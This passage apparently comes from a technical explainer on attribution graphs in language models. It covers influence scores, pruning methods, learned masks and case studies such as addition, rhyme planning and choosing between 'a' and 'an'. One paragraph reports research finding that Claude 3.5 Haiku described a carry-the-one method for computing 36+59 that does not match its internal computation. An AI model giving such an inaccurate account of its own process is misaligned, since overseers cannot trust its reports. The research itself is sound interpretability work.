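5. Compute $A$ and the influences again for the smaller graph. Score each edge by its share $A_{ts}$ times the influence of its target, using the probability $p_t$ if the target is a logit. Keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 98% of the total.

The graph has no cycles, so its paths are finite and the series in step 2 always ends. The formula with the inverse gives the same answer without listing any paths.

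Step 3 needs care when implemented, because Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode multiplies $B$ and the logit probabilities in the opposite order. With their indexing, this would give every node an influence of zero, since logits have no outgoing edges.

A node's influence is the probability that a random walk running backwards through the graph passes through it. The walk starts at a logit. At each step, it picks one of the current node's incoming edges, with probability equal to that edge's share, and moves to the edge's source. It stops when it reaches a node with no inputs.

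### Influence in the four-feature graph

In the small invented graph from the discussion of direct effects, features $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ contribute +1, −1, +4 and +0.25 to the logit. Features $a$ and $b$ also contribute +2 each to $c$. The absolute values of the contributions to the logit add up to 6.25, so the share of $c$ is 4 / 6.25 = 0.64. Features $a$ and $b$ each provide half the input to $c$, so each gets another 0.32 through $c$.

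| Feature | Share of the logit's input | Share through $c$ | Influence | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 0.64 | None | 0.64 | 4 |
| $a$ | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 3 |
| $b$ | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1 |
| $d$ | 0.04 | None | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The full algorithm also ranks embeddings and errors, but the features are enough to show how it works. Their influences sum to 1.64, 80% of which is about 1.31. Features $c$ and $a$ together reach only 1.12. Adding $b$ brings the sum to 1.60, so the pruned graph keeps these three and drops $d$. The second cut keeps all seven remaining edges, including those from the two inputs, because any six of them account for at most 94% of the total edge score.

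The 80% in this rule is a share of the total influence, not of the logit. Removing $d$ would lower the logit from 4.25 to 4, or about 6%. The influences add up to more than 1 because a backward walk that goes through $c$ and then $a$ counts towards the influence of both. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as only a very rough guide to how much influence pruning removes. They chose the values by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read, and call the choice arbitrary. Hanna and Ameisen used the same two values for Qwen-3.

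### The cost of ignoring signs

Removing feature $a$ would lower the logit by 3 and removing feature $b$ would lower it by 1, but the two have the same influence because step 1 discards the minus sign on $b$'s direct contribution.

A feature's total effect and its influence can differ greatly. Suppose a feature adds 3 to a logit directly and subtracts 3 through another feature. Its total effect is zero, so a threshold on total effects would remove it, but its influence may be among the highest in the graph because influence ignores signs. Whether the feature belongs in the circuit depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to change the output can ignore it, but it shows that two parts of the model have opposite effects on the logit. A diagram can still show the signs, since the ranking only determines which nodes and edges to keep.

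Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values. In the example, this gives $a$ an influence of 0.57 and $b$ 0.38, so they no longer tie. But a feature that only suppresses others would then have no influence, and pruning would always remove it. Taking absolute values at least keeps such features in the ranking. It also seems to work reasonably well in practice, since influence predicted the effect of removing a feature better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the logit did.

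### How much of the graph runs through features

Two scores measure how well the features in an attribution graph account for the output. One is the replacement score, which is the share of influence that avoids error nodes. It equals the probability that the backward walk ends at a token embedding rather than an error node.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. It is the share of node inputs that come from something other than an error, with more weight on the inputs of influential nodes:

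$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t n_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t n_t}.$$

The sums run over all nodes with incoming edges. $e_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from errors, and $n_t$ is the node's influence, or its probability if it is a logit.

Suppose again that the dictionary has no feature for $c$, so an error node contributes +4 to the logit. Then 64% of the walks end at this error after one step, and the replacement score is 0.36. The completeness score is higher, 0.53, because it also counts the inputs to $a$, $b$ and $d$, which have no errors. Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more partial credit.

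For one example prompt, they report these scores with 10 million features of either type:

| Transcoders | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, but the replacement scores are far apart, and longer paths could explain most of this gap. On the prompt about Copenhagen, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If each step has an 80% chance of avoiding an error, a path of 2.3 steps avoids them all about 60% of the time. With a 78% chance per step and 3.7 steps, the figure is 40%. These results are close to the two replacement scores, though the calculation is rough because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts. The match suggests that the features of the two dictionaries account for individual steps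 about equally well, and that per-layer graphs do worse mainly because their paths have more steps where an error can occur.

### How far to prune

To compare thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues count every pruned node as an error, so that removing nodes lowers the scores. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, they found:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
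| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first nodes lowers completeness only slightly. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 more but lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The table shows no obvious place to stop. A graph with 137 nodes gives a noticeably fuller account than one with 55, if the reader can cope with the larger graph.

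With the default settings, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, though this depends on prompt length. Much of the reduction in edges follows from the reduction in nodes. If the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, a tenth of the nodes would have about a hundredth of the edges, and the 98% rule would only have to reduce those by another factor of five.

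A pruned graph can still be too large to take in. According to Ameisen and colleagues, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) keeps 95% of the influence, which typically reduces 600 to 5,000 features to between 200 and 700. Researchers therefore finish by hand, choosing the features that seem most relevant and grouping similar ones into supernodes.

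This last selection is the least controlled part of the process. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the output their hand-drawn diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting. For example, a model may need features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem before it can add, but a diagram of how it adds would omit them. They suggest that comparing a family of similar prompts and setting aside the features active on all of them could make the selection more systematic. The website Neuronpedia calculates both scores for a user's selection. It counts only the features the user has grouped, so the scores fall if the diagram leaves out influential ones.

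### Long prompts

On a long prompt, programs usually find the inputs of only the most influential features. Many others appear as sources but have no incoming edges. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to diffusion models, gives each of these features a provisional score, which is the sum of its edges into nodes already processed, each weighted by the influence of its target. The program processes the highest-scoring features next. When it stops, it merges the remaining features into "truncation-error" nodes, so that the edges into each node still add up to the right total. A reader can then see how much of a feature's input comes from parts of the graph that the program never explored.

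In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) reduce the number of nodes before any pruning by training SAEs on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation, such as one question or one answer. Their SAE gives each turn 128 active features, regardless of the turn's length. For one of their examples, a 351-token answer, an ordinary SAE with 128 active features per token would produce about 45,000 feature nodes in a single layer.

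Averaging also changes what the features describe. In one test, the model answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. One of the most active turn-averaged features was for wrong answers to such puzzles, while the ordinary SAE's top features were about digits and arithmetic, and none related to the mistake. But the averages contain almost no information about individual words. When Der and colleagues used the turn-averaged SAE to reconstruct single tokens, the squared error was 1.8 times the squared size of the activations, which is worse than predicting zero. A graph of these features could connect a question to a wrong answer, but it couldn't show which word in the question caused the mistake.

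### Removing paths along with nodes

Most methods score every node in the full graph and then remove those with low scores. A node can therefore be kept because of paths that pruning removes. In the four-feature graph, the total effect of input $x_1$ is 3.25, of which 0.25 goes through $d$. If pruning removes $d$, the input's effect in the remaining graph is 3.

Ge and colleagues correct for this with hierarchical attribution, which scores nodes during the backward pass from the output. When a feature's score falls below the threshold, the method stops the gradient there. Nodes further upstream are still scored, but their scores exclude paths through that feature. They tested 30 thresholds on 20 indirect-object prompts for GPT-2 small, and the resulting graphs consistently accounted for more of the logit than graphs of the same size from the standard method.

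The score here is a feature's activation times the slope of the output, so in a linear graph it equals the total effect, not the influence. As Ge and colleagues define it, the rule compares the signed score with the threshold, so it also removes features that lower the output. They remove all SAE errors before pruning, although they note that errors tend to help the model's performance.

Hierarchical attribution can go wrong when an effect is spread over many features. Suppose an early feature raises the logit by 0.4 through each of ten later features, for a total effect of 4, and each later feature has a total effect of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, hierarchical attribution removes all ten later features, so the early one then gets a score of zero. A method that scored the full graph would keep the early feature but still remove the later ones, leaving it with no path to the output.

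### Learning which parts to keep

All these methods score each part of the graph separately, but a node's importance can depend on what else is in the circuit. An alternative is to treat pruning as an optimisation problem and look for a small circuit that works well as a whole.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, did this for circuits made of attention heads and MLPs. They give every edge from component $j$ to component $i$ a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, called a mask. The input to component $i$ is then

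$$\sum_{j} \left( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right),$$

where $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the prompt, and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on a slightly altered prompt that calls for a different answer. A mask of 1 leaves the edge intact, and a mask of 0 replaces what passes along it. Training adjusts all the masks together, to keep the output close to the original model's while making most masks zero. At the end, each mask is rounded to 0 or 1.

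On a varied set of indirect-object prompts for GPT-2, the method found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method, at the same accuracy. A more convincing test used two small transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. The method recovered both perfectly. It also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges between components. Circuits with about 1,500 of those edges (0.04%) matched the full model on a logic task.

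*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* applies the idea to SAE features. It uses four SAEs, placed on the residual stream about ten layers apart, and learns a mask for each feature at each token position. If the mask is 0, the feature takes its average value for that position. It trains the masks to match the full model's difference in logits between the right and wrong answers, with a penalty that limits the number of features.

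Learned masks gave better results than ranking features by integrated gradients on all the tasks in the study. The gap was small for subject-verb agreement but large when the model had to predict the output of Python code that looks up a name in a dictionary. On that task, circuits from integrated gradients never recovered half of the model's performance. One of the learned circuits retained 95% of the performance with fewer than 20 features. Varying the penalty produced ten circuits of different sizes, and the features in the smaller ones nearly always appeared in the larger ones too, so the selection doesn't seem arbitrary.

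These circuits have no error nodes, which makes the result more impressive. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that error nodes can make a bad SAE look good. The less an SAE captures, the more information ends up in its error node, which counts as a single node. A worse SAE can therefore produce a smaller circuit with the same performance.

But the circuit has few features partly because it covers less of the model's computation. Its SAEs are ten layers apart, so it shows what information the model needs at four depths but not how the model computes that information in between. It can also include features for information that the model doesn't use at that depth. On the indirect-object task, a person's name has to pass through all four SAEs to reach the output, so it needs a feature in each of them even if the layers in between never use it.

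The optimisation can also discard features that matter. Suppose two features do the same job and either is enough. Scoring them one at a time gives each a score of zero, so pruning removes both. A learned mask keeps one, because removing both would change the output, but the penalty favours removing the other. The resulting circuit works but doesn't show that the model has a backup. Training the mask could also select features that produce the right answer in a way the full model doesn't.

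### Features that matter together

Chen and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to take combinations into account. Their basic method is attribution patching applied to cross-layer transcoder features. The score of feature $f$ at one token position is

$$S_f = \Delta a_f \sum_{\ell} d_f^{\ell} \cdot \nabla_{\ell}\, m,$$

where $\Delta a_f$ is the difference in the feature's activation between two inputs, $d_f^{\ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $\nabla_{\ell}\, m$ is the slope of the metric with respect to the residual stream there. The score is therefore an estimate of the feature's effect on the metric, and has nothing to do with influence. For each prompt, they keep the $K$ features with the largest absolute scores.

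They then take a second look at the features near the cut-off. For each of these, they pick eight features that are safely in the circuit and measure the synergy of each pair:

$$\text{Syn}(b, c) = M(b, c) - M(b) - M(c).$$

Here $M$ is how much of the original metric the features restore. Synergy is positive if two features together restore more than the sum of what they restore alone. A feature with positive median synergy moves up in the ranking, while one with negative median synergy keeps its original score.

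In Llama-3.2-1B, this restored a layer-0 feature for words beginning with "J" that had fallen just below the cut-off. The feature had positive synergy with a layer-5 feature for given names, as one would expect if the model uses the first letter to help recognise a name like "Jacob". It had negative synergy with a feature specifically for "Jacob", which suggests that the "J" and "Jacob" features overlap.

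The table shows the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the pruned replacement on the indirect-object task, where lower is better. "Exact patching" ranks features by the measured effect of replacing each one alone.

| Model and ranking | 50 features | 100 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, estimated effect | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, with synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |
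| Llama-3.2-1B, exact patching | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, estimated effect | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, with synergy | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, exact patching | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Synergy helps with 50 features, but the advantage almost disappears at 100. Chen and colleagues needed 75 features without synergy to match the results of 50 with it, so using it can reduce the labelling work by a third. The improvement is still modest, since the share of the model's performance that 50 features retained rose only from 27% to 30%. For Llama with 50 features, the standard deviation of the KL divergence is about 0.6, several times the gain.

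Beyond 50 features, exact patching does clearly worse than the estimates, even though it should give the most accurate scores. Chen and colleagues found that replacing a single feature usually had no effect, because other features made up for it. On average, only about 255 features in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any measurable effect when replaced alone. Exact patching can't rank the rest, since they all score zero, and past about 200 features it was no better than choosing at random. This redundancy is a problem for pruning that measuring one feature at a time more accurately won't solve.

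The synergy method catches only some of these cases. It never tests pairs in which both features are far below the cut-off, even if they matter a great deal together. And because it uses the median over eight partners, it may miss a feature that depends on just one of them.

### Dictionaries with fewer connections

Pruning would be easier if the graph started with fewer edges. A typical feature has a few strong inputs and many weak ones. Removing any one weak input makes little difference, but together they can account for a large part of the feature's activation, and the usual training doesn't discourage having so many of them.

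One could instead train the transcoders so that each feature depends on only a few others. Let $V$ be the matrix of virtual weights, the fixed connections from earlier features to later ones. A learned mask $M$ of zeros and ones removes most of them, and the later features' activations become

$$f_{\text{later}} = \sigma\big((M \odot V)\, f_{\text{earlier}}\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The training loss penalises connections as well as reconstruction errors. Two features are then either connected on every prompt or never, so nobody has to choose a threshold for edges afterwards. This would also remove much of the interference that makes ordinary virtual weights hard to interpret.

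The results so far are preliminary. In an early trial with Pythia-70M, many features and connections made sense, but a typical feature still had around a hundred connections, and allowing fewer made the reconstruction worse. A large share of the features stopped activating during training, though this also happened with ordinary dictionaries in the same setup.

Even if the training worked better, using the same mask for every prompt could remove a connection that matters only in rare contexts. Dictionaries also tend to split broad concepts into narrow ones. If there are separate features for dogs, horses and dozens of other animals but none for animals in general, a later feature that responds to any animal needs a connection to each of them. A strict limit on connections would then remove some of those connections, although the model may treat all the animals alike.

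## What pruned circuits have shown about particular tasks

A pruned graph still consists of numbered features joined by weighted arrows. To interpret it, someone labels the features, groups those with the same role into supernodes, and follows the strongest paths from the prompt to the output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contains groups of features for Dallas, Texas and capitals, and groups that promote particular outputs, labelled "say a capital" and "say Austin". One path runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". A shortcut leads from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas, so the model seems to combine two-step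 reasoning with a direct association.

They then changed these features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital". When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before running these experiments, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. But they published only their successes, and they estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

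### Labels and supernodes

Features near either end of the model are the easiest to label. Many early-layer features respond to a single word or a few related words, and many late-layer features promote a single word or a few. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and Ameisen and colleagues label them partly by looking at which other features they connect to. This often helps, but a label chosen because it fits the graph is not independent evidence that the graph makes sense.

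Grouping features depends even more on judgement. In the prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for completing the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues put them in one supernode. On a prompt about digital cameras, the same three features might belong in different groups.

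They generally want the features in a supernode to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. Beyond that, they group features by the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote or their edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They also include features only partly about the concept, such as a member of their "Michael Jordan" supernode that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on the name.

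### How far the labels can be trusted

Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable SAE features were, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8. The 30 features with the largest total effects on a subject-verb agreement task averaged 62.3, and the top 30 for a classifier of biographies averaged 81.5. The features in a circuit may therefore be easier to interpret than a random sample would suggest. But although the raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, they often described a feature by topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

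The biography classifier is also a practical test of feature labels. Marks and colleagues trained it on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then found a circuit of 67 features, inspected each by hand, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. Many of these responded to gendered names and pronouns.

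After the researchers set those 55 features to zero, the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. For comparison, they instead removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set, and got almost the same two figures. Choosing features by reading their labels therefore worked about as well as choosing them with the balanced set, which the researchers had deliberately not used for the first selection.

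Separating gender from profession needs only rough feature labels, but explaining arithmetic needs more precise ones. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that activates when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. From the example texts alone, they first thought it represented sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next. They corrected the mistake by checking the feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. An exhaustive check like this isn't possible for a feature about refusing requests, for example, because nobody can list all the possible inputs.

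### Automating the work

A researcher can take one to two hours to label and group a whole graph by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors or connections, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses fixed rules instead. The method runs short test prompts about the relevant concepts and records where each feature is most active. A feature that consistently peaks on "Texas" gets the name "Texas", and one that peaks on "is" immediately before "Austin" becomes "Say (Austin)". Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. Anyone can reproduce these names and groupings, but the choice of test prompts limits how good the names can be.

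Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to do all the describing and grouping of features. For each feature, the model receives five texts that activate the feature and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, and writes a short description. It then sorts the 50 features with the highest influence into named groups, adds the others in batches, and merges or drops groups that don't help. Annotating a graph of about 80 nodes costs a few cents, and annotating one of about 585 costs around 60 cents.

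They compared the results with 15 graphs for Gemma-2-2B that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 83% of the time with automatic groups made from the top 100 features and 67% with human ones. When it had to recognise texts that activate a supernode, it scored 82% with both.

The first test favours the automatic groups because it measures whether the features in a group have similar descriptions, and GPT-5 mini sorts features by their descriptions. If two features respond to different things but feed the same later node, a person might reasonably group them. The automatic method can't do this, since it receives no information about edges, layers or word positions.

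A task with a known answer gives better evidence. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, each of which requires the model to identify a state or country before naming its capital. Their method found a supernode for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two others it missed the relevant features, and in the last one the pruned graph contained no relevant features. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely. On arithmetic, however, the method's labels were too coarse to show the structure earlier work had found.

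When annotation takes little effort, researchers can also search for circuits that nobody had thought to look for. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for prompts from Wikipedia, had a second language model pick ten for them to read, and found two of those interesting. In one, the model continued the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active, although the prompt never mentions water. With more text, the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may already have been representing the river. The researchers didn't test this by changing the features.

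### Agreement across a relative clause

After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb must agree with "athlete", even though "managers" is closer and plural. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M predicts the correct verb form. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and measured the model's relative preference for verbs such as "do" and "does". They found the 86-node circuit described in the discussion of pruning, which includes some error nodes.

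The circuit has two pathways. Both start at the subject, where features in the embedding and the early layers detect whether the noun is singular or plural. In the first pathway, these features generally promote verb forms that match the subject. In the second, features at the next word detect the start of a relative clause. Attention then moves the information about the subject to the end of the clause, where features in later layers promote the right form of the verb.

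In the second pathway, the features' activations must depend on the subject's number as well as the start of a clause, even though their labels mention only the clause. Both sentences in a pair have the word "that" in the same place, so a feature that responded only to this word would have a total effect of zero and would not be in the circuit.

Marks and colleagues also studied sentences where a prepositional phrase comes between the subject and the verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". The circuit for these sentences shares over 85% of its features with the one for relative clauses, and many of the same features detect the start of either kind of phrase. This small model processes the two structures in mostly the same way, although a linguist would analyse them differently.

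The overlap was smaller with the circuits for simple sentences ("The parents") and for agreement inside the clause ("The athlete that the managers"). Neither task has a phrase to skip between the noun and the verb, and both circuits run from features for the noun's number to features for the verb's form. It is unclear how much of the difference is real, because Marks and colleagues pruned these two circuits with a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.1, which would have removed some shared features.

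The two pathways describe only how the nodes with the largest effects fit together. Most of the model's performance depends on the smaller effects that pruning removed.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "95" when given "calc: 36+59=". Ameisen and colleagues traced this answer in an attribution graph. To label the features, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign. A feature for sums near a certain value appears as a diagonal band, while a feature that depends on last digits appears as a regular grid.

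The graph contains separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the answer:

- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 9 activate "add something ending in 9". Together with the matching features for 6, this activates a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which in turn activates "the sum ends in 5".
- **Size.** Features such as "add something near 57" activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. This activates "the sum is near 92".

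The size information comes at more than one level of precision. The paths combine at the end to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Neither the final digit nor the approximate size is enough to determine the answer alone.

A model needs intermediate features, such as the one for 6 and 9, to get from two numbers to their sum. Ameisen and colleagues call these lookup table features because they act like entries in a memorised addition table.

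To test the graph, the researchers set groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Doing this to the features for a last digit of 6 suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, including "the sum is near 92". The model then confidently answered "98". Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the size path and left the last digit unchanged.

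The 8 in "98" is the last digit of 9 plus 9, as if the second number's 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give an answer ending in 2, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered "91". Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Still, in both cases the first digit stayed at 9 while the last one changed, which is good evidence that the model handles the two digits at least partly separately.

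When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described a different method, the one taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. They traced the answer "95" in that conversation and found the same kinds of features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process that it can't report on.

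The feature for 6 and 9 is also active on texts that don't look like sums, such as a list of references that includes volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume came out in 1995, 36 years after 1959, so predicting the year also involves adding a 6 and a 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Suppressing the 6 and 9 feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction through the later features for sums.

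In other cases, the direct and indirect effects work against each other. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly answers "27". The features for 4 plus 5 directly promote "9", the wrong answer. Together with features that detect the type of expression, they also activate later features that use the 9 as an intermediate result.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The accountant circuit described at the beginning is one of many that Hanna and Ameisen traced in five Qwen-3 models. Their prompts describe 458 professions and objects, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". Each prompt starts with a completed example to show the model what kind of sentence to write.

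All the models recognised more than 80% of the cases that call for "a", but this is easy because "a" is far more common. The results for "an" depended on the size of the model:

| Parameters | Share of "an" cases correct | Active features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | None, since they always chose "a" | Very few |
| 4 and 8 billion | In between, rising with size | Many when correct, far fewer when wrong |
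| 14 billion | Over 80% | Many in both cases |

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, models with at least 4 billion parameters generally continued with the expected noun. The mid-sized models have difficulty using that noun one word earlier, to predict the article. The last column shows part of the reason: in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the relevant features often fail to activate in time.

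To study planning features across hundreds of prompts, Hanna and Ameisen used a rule to identify them. A feature had to be active at the last word of the prompt. It also had to promote the expected noun (or the beginning of it), or the noun had to appear in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. The rule gave similar results to picking the features by hand.

They first measured how much of the prompt's influence on the output passes through these features. On prompts that call for "an", the share tended to be larger when the model chose correctly. On prompts that call for "a", the pattern was reversed and weaker, even though about as many planning features were active. This makes sense if "a" is the default, because the model then needs information about the noun mainly to override it.

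The interventions support this explanation. When Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero on prompts that a model had answered correctly, the correct article became less likely. When they multiplied the features' activations by five on prompts it had got wrong, the correct article became much more likely. Both interventions had almost no effect when the correct article was "a".

Some of the expected result follows from the experiment's design, because a disturbance can only lower a model's score on prompts it answered correctly and only raise it on prompts it got wrong. Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated the experiment with the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them by five didn't help, so the improvement from multiplying planning features is stronger evidence than the harm from zeroing them. The improvement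 also occurred in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they have much of the same circuit but often don't activate it strongly enough.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested the simpler explanation that the accountant features directly raise the logit of "an". They changed the planning features again but froze all the other features, so that only direct effects remained. Setting the planning features to zero now did less harm, and multiplying them by five made the result worse as often as it made it better. Most of their useful effect must therefore pass through other features. The experiment alone doesn't show which ones, but the circuit's "say a/an" features, which lie between the noun and the article, are obvious candidates.

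Hanna and Ameisen found further evidence for this when they strengthened the planning features while the models were writing children's stories. The models often produced the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. These features don't seem to be enough to produce an article unless the rest of the sentence requires one.

### Other kinds of planning

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar circuit for choosing between "is" and "are". If four of five dogs leave, the model has to work out that one remains before it can write "there is". Small models got the number right but still wrote "there are 1 dog". This case makes it less likely that the models treat "an accountant" as a single unit, because "is 1" is not a common phrase in the way "an accountant" is.

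The method worked less well for the Spanish articles "el" and "la". The models had few active planning features on these prompts, and changing those features made little difference. For Chinese measure words, which vary with the noun that follows, the circuits often had no features for the specific measure word. Swapping the planning features between prompts still produced the expected measure word up to 52% of the time, but only about half as often when the other features were frozen. The missing steps may therefore exist in the model but be hidden in the transcoders' errors. This result is tentative because it comes from only ten sentences.

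Longer-range planning seems to differ between models. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a poem after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the next line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed how the model led up to the rhyme. When the researchers added features for a new final word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

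The Qwen-3 models mostly seem to select a rhyme only as they near the end of the second line. In the circuits that Hanna and Ameisen traced, features that detect the approaching line ending direct attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyming sound are active. Changing those features made the larger models produce a new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the models were selecting a sound without adapting the earlier words to it.

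Hanna and Ameisen studied models of up to 14 billion parameters and describe their work as the largest feature-circuit study on open models to date. They say that a lack of open transcoders for large models is limiting such studies. They also couldn't study more complicated planning, because the models they had transcoders for weren't good enough at it.

### From one prompt to a task

To explain a task instead of a single sentence, Marks and colleagues average effects over many inputs. If $E_{i,p}(x_k)$ is the total effect of feature $i$ at word position $p$ on input $x_k$, the score for $n$ sentences that follow one template is

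$$\bar{E}_{i,p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} E_{i,p}(x_k).$$

For texts without a common template, they first add up the effects over all positions:

$$\bar{E}_{i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{p} E_{i,p}(x_k).$$

Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an effect of 1 at position 2 in one text and an effect of 1 at position 7 in another. Averaging each position separately gives two nodes with a score of 0.5 each, and a threshold of 0.6 would remove both. Summing the effects across positions before averaging gives one node with a score of 1. However, summing also lets opposite effects at different positions cancel, and a summed circuit couldn't show the second pathway for agreement, in which information moves between words.

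Adding up effects across positions allowed Marks and colleagues to study tasks that nobody had defined in advance. They grouped texts on which Pythia-70M seemed to be doing something similar internally, and computed a circuit for each of thousands of groups. In one group, all the texts continue with "to", and the circuit contained two mechanisms. One recognises words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and the other recognises an object in between, as in "They asked us to". A circuit for a task can therefore contain several mechanisms, and a single input may not use all of them.

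Each attribution graph explains one prompt, and comparing only the pruned graphs can underestimate how many features the prompts share. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three diagrams looked very similar, and the supernodes shared across languages contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs.

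Supernodes can also hide changes in their members from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A "say during" supernode could appear in all twelve diagrams and contain different features each time. Hanna and Ameisen avoid this problem by defining planning features with a rule and then measuring the whole group's effect on every prompt.

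### Connections that hold for every prompt

Another way to generalise is to start from the virtual weights, which are the same on every prompt. To reduce interference between unrelated features, Ameisen and colleagues looked at a narrow task, keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts. This left 2,931 features in their 18-layer model.

Within this set, most of the connections made sense. Features for sums ending in 5 receive input from the lookup table features for 6 plus 9 and for 7 plus 8, among others. The graph for 36 + 59 shows the 6 plus 9 feature but not the 7 plus 8 feature, which is inactive on that prompt. The virtual weights therefore show more of the addition table than any one attribution graph could.

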